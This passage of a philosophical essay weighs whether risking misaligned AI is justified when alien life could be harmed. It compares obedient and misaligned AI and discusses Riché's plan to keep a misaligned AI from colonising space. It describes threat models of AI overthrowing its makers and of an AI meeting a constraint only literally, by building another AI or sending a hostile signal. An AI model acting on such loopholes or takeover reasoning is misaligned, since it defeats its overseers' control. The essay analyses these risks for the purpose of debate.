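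### May we favour our own species?

A defender of the launch could reply that we don't have to be impartial. Parents may save their own child instead of two strangers, and governments spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners. Bostrom observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If we may favour our own species in the same way, the aliens' losses might count for only a tenth as much as ours. In the model, this would raise the acceptable risk from 49% to 88% for 22 worlds, and from 2% to 18% for 1,000.

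But these familiar kinds of favouritism concern whom we help. A mother may give her kidney to her own child when a stranger needs it just as badly, but she may not take the stranger's kidney for her child. A government may build a hospital at home instead of abroad, but it may not test the hospital's drugs on foreigners without their consent. If the jeep driver can save five people from drowning only by running over a walker, most people would think she must stop even if one of the five were her daughter.

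Favouritism seems to allow some risk to strangers. A father may speed slightly to get his dying daughter to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in a little more danger. But the pedestrians may need to do the same for their own children one day, so a rule allowing slight speeding in emergencies can be good for everyone. Aliens would gain nothing from a rule that allowed us to endanger them. The allowance also has limits, so the father may not drive along a crowded pavement if each person on it would have a one in 40 chance of being hit.

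War is a harder case. Many people think that a country under attack may bomb an enemy arms factory to protect its citizens, even if it knows that some civilians nearby will die. But the enemy's attack makes the bombing necessary, and the aliens haven't attacked us. The threat to living humans comes from disease and old age, which the aliens didn't cause. If they were about to send a hostile AI of their own, we might be allowed to defend ourselves in ways that would otherwise be wrong.

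It is also unclear whether belonging to the same species is enough to justify favouritism. Parents have cared for their children, and citizens share laws and institutions, but two humans on opposite sides of the Earth may share little except their biology. A defender of favouring humans could answer that humans also share a history and depend on one another. That may be a good reason to help other humans first, but it doesn't explain why the constraint against killing shouldn't also protect someone outside that history.

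We can test the defence by reversing the positions. Suppose aliens 1,000 light years away are dying of old age and plan to build an AI that might cure them. They do Bostrom's calculation, leave humans out because we are not their kind, and launch the AI at a 90% risk. It turns out to be misaligned, kills its makers and eventually surrounds our Sun with solar collectors. If favouritism towards one's own species permits such a gamble, the aliens have done us no wrong. Anyone who accepts that result must also accept that the constraint against killing gives strangers little protection whenever other people's lives depend on breaking it.

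Favouritism towards humans may still matter a great deal for people who didn't build the AI. A donor choosing between funding a cancer ward and funding research to protect aliens from someone else's AI is deciding whom to help, and she may put the human patients first. The developer who launches the AI can't justify it by appealing to favouritism if launching it counts as doing the harm.

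## Would the aliens be safer if the AI were aligned or never built?

The calculations so far assume that an AI harms aliens only if it is misaligned. But many people call an AI aligned when it does what humans want, and humans may want stars that other species live around. An AI that served humans perfectly but killed everyone else would have aims that conflict with the interests of other sentient beings, so "obedient" describes it better than "aligned". If an obedient AI would also conquer or displace aliens, the danger to them is a reason to oppose harmful expansion by anyone, and only partly a reason to avoid losing control of the AI.

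### Humans who keep control

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI development, an AI fills the universe with utopian colonies for Americans and their allies. The forum post *Colonialism in space* says that this AI might count as a coloniser if aliens exist, although the scenario assumes they don't.

People could also have moral motives for taking alien stars. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* compares utilitarianism with "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. A living body is an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so in theory a utilitarian with enough power would take it apart and use the atoms to make something happier. An AI that followed total utilitarianism perfectly might therefore clear an inhabited planet as readily as Clippy would.

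Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that humans should prefer to see space settled by their own descendants, who are more likely to pursue what humans would value on reflection. They were asking who might settle space if humanity died out, but the same reasoning could tempt people to displace existing aliens. Even people who care about aliens may want a degree of control that would leave aliens living under human rule. For example, a commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* suggests that if humans controlled the whole reachable universe, they could choose the best mixture of human-descended minds and naturally evolved aliens.

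In the earlier illustration, humans had a 10% chance of building a misaligned AI, which would then have a 25% chance of harming an alien within reach. Suppose that if humans don't build a misaligned AI, they build an obedient one. Using figures that are also invented, say this AI has a 90% chance of expanding, because its owners want to expand into space, and a 10% chance of harming the alien if it does.

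| Kind of AI | Chance that humans build it | Chance that it then harms the alien | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Obedient | 90% | 9% | 8.1% |

The obedient AI is much less dangerous than the misaligned one, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the alien's 10.6% total risk because humans are much more likely to build it. If developers could guarantee obedience, that risk would fall only to 9%. If an obedient AI harmed the alien in more than 28% of its expansions, the alien would be safer with a misaligned one.

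Nobody knows how careful humans would be. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Maxime Riché, 2025) quotes Anthony DiGiovanni (2021), who notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals. DiGiovanni weighs this against factory farming and the genocides of the last two centuries.

If humans never built a powerful AI, this danger would disappear, but humans might still spread through space more slowly and harm aliens themselves. A powerful AI could protect aliens from others, so the aliens' safety would depend on the AI's aims.

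### What a safe AI would have to want

Carlsmith thinks we should try to be beings that aliens wouldn't dread if they learned they were about to create us. That means giving some weight to what aliens want simply because they want it. We shouldn't kill, enslave or oppress them, and we should help them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

Carlsmith also wants us to respect boundaries. If a group of kind, law-abiding people spent all their money on paperclips, a liberal society would leave them alone. Similarly, he thinks a person who woke up with enormous power on a planet of peaceful paperclip makers who never suffered should mostly let them carry on, even if that person could put the metal to much better use.

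An AI with these aims might still invade some planets. Carlsmith accepts that preventing torture can justify crossing a boundary, and he mentions a story by Yudkowsky in which humans meet a species that eats its own conscious children. He also admits that nobody has settled what belongs to whom, including whether wild animals have rights to their territory. A rule against killing alien animals or destroying what they need to live would protect them more clearly than a rule about property.

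A general love of life would not be enough to protect the aliens either. In a discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), one commenter expects that, after enough reflection, he would care about all possible minds and give no special consideration to those that already exist. An AI that reached the same conclusion might replace living aliens with minds it found more appealing. The aliens would be safe only if the AI had a special concern for beings who already exist, or a constraint against killing them. Its ethics would have to resemble the person-affecting and deontological views that set astronomical waste aside.

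Soares argues that an AI won't come to care about aliens just by becoming intelligent. When people ask him why an AI should have human values instead of its own, he answers that wanting strange minds to flourish in their own ways is itself a human value. Wishing an ant queen well doesn't make her wish us well in return. If we want an AI to care about aliens, we have to find out how to make it care.

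Paul, the commenter who thinks an AI might spare humans because doing so would use so few resources, disputes part of this. He points out that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones. As he understands Yudkowsky, human kindness depends on so many accidents of evolution that perhaps 5% of alien species would have it, and almost no AIs would. Paul finds this unconvincing because humans, the only example of advanced minds we have, turned out at least slightly kind. Another comment paraphrases his argument as starting with a 50% chance that another kind of mind would share this trait, which further evidence might reduce to 10% but not to 0.1%.

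Some participants worry that a well-meaning AI could ruin creatures it didn't understand while trying to help them. The AI could avoid this by leaving them alone. A constraint against killing doesn't require anyone to improve the aliens' lives, so an AI that kept away from inhabited systems would satisfy it. It would still have to recognise alien life, which may be hard if that life is very unlike ours.

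Making an AI care too much about aliens could also be dangerous. Suppose it counted every mind equally and met 10³³ simulated aliens who wanted to dismantle Earth for raw materials. They would outnumber us by about 10²³ to one, and the AI might help them. An AI that refused to kill anyone would not help them do this.

### If someone else would have killed them

Another expanding civilisation might have killed the aliens later if our AI hadn't. On a comparative account of harm, our AI would then have deprived them only of the years they would have lived before the other civilisation attacked.

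Suppose our AI kills 10 billion aliens whose natural lifespan is 80 years, and another civilisation's machines would have killed them 20 years later. An alien aged 30 loses 20 years instead of 50, while one aged 70 loses 10 years either way. If ages are spread evenly, the average loss falls from 40 years to 17.5, and the total from 400 billion years to 175 billion. For aliens with a lifespan of *L* years and a second attack *g* years after the first, the average loss is *g* − *g*²/(2*L*) years if *g* is at most *L*.

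| Time until the second attack | Average loss with an 80-year lifespan | Average loss with a million-year lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 20 years | 17.5 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 years | 40 years | 9,950 years |
| It never comes | 40 years | 500,000 years |

If the second attack would come more than a natural lifespan after the first, it makes no difference to the aliens whom the first one kills. For short-lived aliens, the gap would nearly always be that long. If two civilisations expanded towards each other at close to the speed of light, our AI would arrive less than 80 years before its rival only within about 40 light years of the border. On Hanson and colleagues' estimates, each civilisation's territory would be hundreds of millions of light years across.

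For long-lived aliens, however, the loss from the first attack would be 98% smaller if a second attack would have come 10,000 years later anyway. These aliens are also the distant victims whom necessitarians can most confidently count, so the possibility of a second attack weakens the necessitarian reason to prevent misaligned AI more than it first seems to.

Most deontologists would say that killing the aliens was still wrong, however soon the second attack would have come. Franz, the SS officer in the earlier example, killed his victim even though Hans would have done the same. If a rival's attack excused our AI's builders, two civilisations that attacked at the same moment could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other, and nobody would have harmed the ten billion aliens who died.

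The rival might still make the killing easier to justify. In Woollard's shooting case, it took less to justify killing Victor because he was about to die anyway. If the aliens had only days to live, a cure for a fatal human disease might therefore justify killing them, even though profit could not. But the builders would need to know that the other attack was coming, and we have no evidence of any such attack. For all they know, the other civilisation would have protected the aliens.

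### Does finding aliens make human extinction matter less?

In 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok argued on a forum that the discovery of aliens should change longtermists' priorities. Parfit had held that the difference between a war that kills everyone and one that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace, because only extinction ends the human future. But if aliens would settle the stars anyway and live equally good lives there, much of that extra loss disappears. Tabarrok concluded that longtermists would then have less reason for caution about technologies that might either destroy us or bring a wonderful future.

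One reply is that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would leave the stars to the aliens, whereas an AI could take the stars and destroy any aliens it met. Finding aliens could therefore make most kinds of human extinction less important but misaligned AI more important.

*Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, another forum post, had already made a similar distinction, and a commenter quantified it using Finnveden's estimates that other civilisations would eventually settle about 70% of what humanity otherwise would have. If alien settlement is as valuable as ours, extinction loses 30% of the value, while an AI that produces nothing of value loses all of it. Preventing that AI is then about three times as good as preventing extinction. Another commenter doubted that every AI catastrophe would shut out aliens. He argued that a disaster need not involve a single AI that expands through space,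 and he would not give any prediction about the world afterwards a probability above 90%.

Toby Ord's response, which Riché also quotes, is that we are probably alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If so, the original longtermist argument still holds.

Most of this debate is about potential value, because it is about who will use the stars. On a strict person-affecting view, the loss of the human future never made extinction worse, so Tabarrok's argument is no reason to worry about extinction less. The reply to him does offer a new reason to worry about misaligned AI, provided that the view counts the aliens the AI would kill.

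### Riché's case for keeping a misaligned AI at home

Riché tests whether other civilisations would take most of the resources humanity would otherwise use, and whether they would do about as much good with them as humanity would. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he estimates that others would recover 84% of our share, or 64% on more conservative figures.

These estimates depend on which decision theory we use. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. It favours planning for a universe where we are alone, since our choice affects the most resources there, and Riché finds his first hypothesis mostly false on this approach. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice is evidence for, such as what exact copies of us would do elsewhere. Universes with more civilisations may contain more of these copies, so they count for more,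 and the estimates of 84% and 64% apply.

Riché guesses that other civilisations would produce at least 90% as much value as ours from the same resources. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives about 75%, so he assumes that only a quarter of the value of our expansion would be lost if we never expanded. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* uses this figure to compare several kinds of work. He assumes that an aligned AI always expands and produces a value of 1, while a misaligned one expands half the time and produces nothing. If *a* is the chance that humanity's expansion is aligned, given that it happens, then leaving space to other civilisations has a value of *C* = 0.75*a*.

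The next table applies his formulas to his more optimistic scenario, in which alignment succeeds half the time and *a* is two-thirds. It leaves out his adjustment for how hard each probability is to change.

| What the work makes more likely | Marginal value | If others recover nothing | If others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity expands | *a* − *C* | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays at home | *C* | 0 | 0.50 |
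| Humanity's expansion is aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping a misaligned AI at home, which Riché calls "Plan B", goes from worthless to half as valuable as alignment. In his pessimistic scenario, where alignment succeeds 1% of the time, the value of Plan B falls to about 0.015, because he expects other civilisations to be about as bad at alignment as we are.

In his calculation, which is meant for impartial longtermists, aliens matter for the civilisations they might build. Someone who cares about existing aliens can support Plan B simply because a misaligned AI would otherwise kill them. She doesn't need either of his hypotheses, that the aliens would fill our share of the universe or that they would make better use of it than we would.

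Riché suggests carrying out Plan B by giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonise space. Developers could remove this desire if they later succeeded in making an AI that accepts correction. One objection is that people who failed to make an AI care about humans would probably also fail to make it avoid colonising space. Riché quotes a remark from Finnveden that supports this objection, since an AI that had overthrown its makers would have shown how little control they had over its values. Riché hopes that some effects of training would survive a partial failure. Even then, the AI might satisfy its desire only literally, by building a different AI to expand into space or by sending a hostile signal.

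Riché's approach also implies that preventing weak misaligned AIs from rebelling could be harmful if a stronger AI took over later instead. A weak AI might destroy humanity and then break down, leaving space to aliens. Riché calls this speculative and quite unlikely, but few person-affecting or deontological thinkers would accept the implication. A person-affecting view counts the 8 billion humans alive now, so it would need a very strong reason to leave them exposed to the weak AI, and a deontologist would not let them die to keep space free for aliens.

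### What concern for aliens would support

The table compares five ways of protecting aliens.

| Measure | Against a misaligned AI from Earth | Against an obedient AI | Against other civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never building a powerful AI | Full protection | Full protection | None |
| Delaying until AI is reliably obedient | Good protection | None | None |
| Giving AI aims that protect other minds | Only if training works | Good protection | Some, if the AI defends aliens |
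| Limiting expansion | Only if the AI keeps to the limits | Good protection | None |
| Broadcasting a warning | Some | Some | Very little |

Never building the AI would deny living humans whatever cures it might bring. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky say humanity should back off for the foreseeable future but still build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about how to do it safely. They think this is the best course both for people alive today and for nonhuman minds. Judging by Bostrom's model, those two groups could disagree about how long to wait. Delay also helps aliens less than it did in the earlier model if obedient AIs endanger them too. With the invented figures above, even a delay that eliminated misalignment would reduce an alien's risk by only about 15%.

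Developers could use the time to work on aligning AI with more than human values. When a reader asked Riché whether alignment would have to stop being centred on humans, he agreed that an impartial version would treat alien values much like our own. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) reports that Bostrom has also proposed a notion of alignment that goes beyond human values. The essay argues that rational minds may not all converge on shared norms, though one hope is that advanced minds everywhere would recognise them. Voters and companies would also be harder to persuade, because they would be paying for an AI that sometimes put aliens' interests before theirs.

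Limiting its expansion is a less demanding requirement for an AI. *Colonialism in space* contrasts explorers who set up small outposts to protect primitive life with colonisers who take most of a system's resources, and suggests that there may be no stable middle course. A commenter proposed one in which explorers exploit only systems without complex life and leave the rest as nature reserves. If complex life is rare, they would give up very little. This would suit deontologists, since taking a lifeless system usually violates nobody's rights. Another commenter feared that ruthless colonisers would gather more resources and win, unless the restrained explorers armed themselves by dismantling every planet except the inhabited ones. That might keep the inhabitants alive, but they would lose the rest of their solar system to a defence they hadn't requested.

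One strange proposal is to broadcast a warning that Earth may soon create a hostile AI, with advice never to run a program or build a machine from Earth without first verifying who sent it. The warning could reach aliens before a hostile signal did, and long before any probe. Aliens 2.5 million light years away would have about 25,000 years to prepare for a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light. The message might also restrain the AI, which would gain less from taking over Earth if it could no longer count on fooling distant listeners, and it could include a promise of better treatment for any AI that had spared its makers.

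Critics reply that a warning signal powerful enough to be useful would take an enormous amount of energy, and that nobody knows where to aim it. Old civilisations with probes nearby may already know what is happening here. If humans later built a safe AI, the warning would make aliens distrust its offers of help. Campaigning for the broadcast could also make other work on AI safety look ridiculous, and the money spent on it could instead save human lives now. A builder who has already lost control of an AI may owe its potential victims a warning, just as someone who has poisoned a teapot owes one to anyone who might drink from it. But alien animals and societies without radio could not receive the warning, and a young civilisation around a single star might understand it and still be unable to defend itself.
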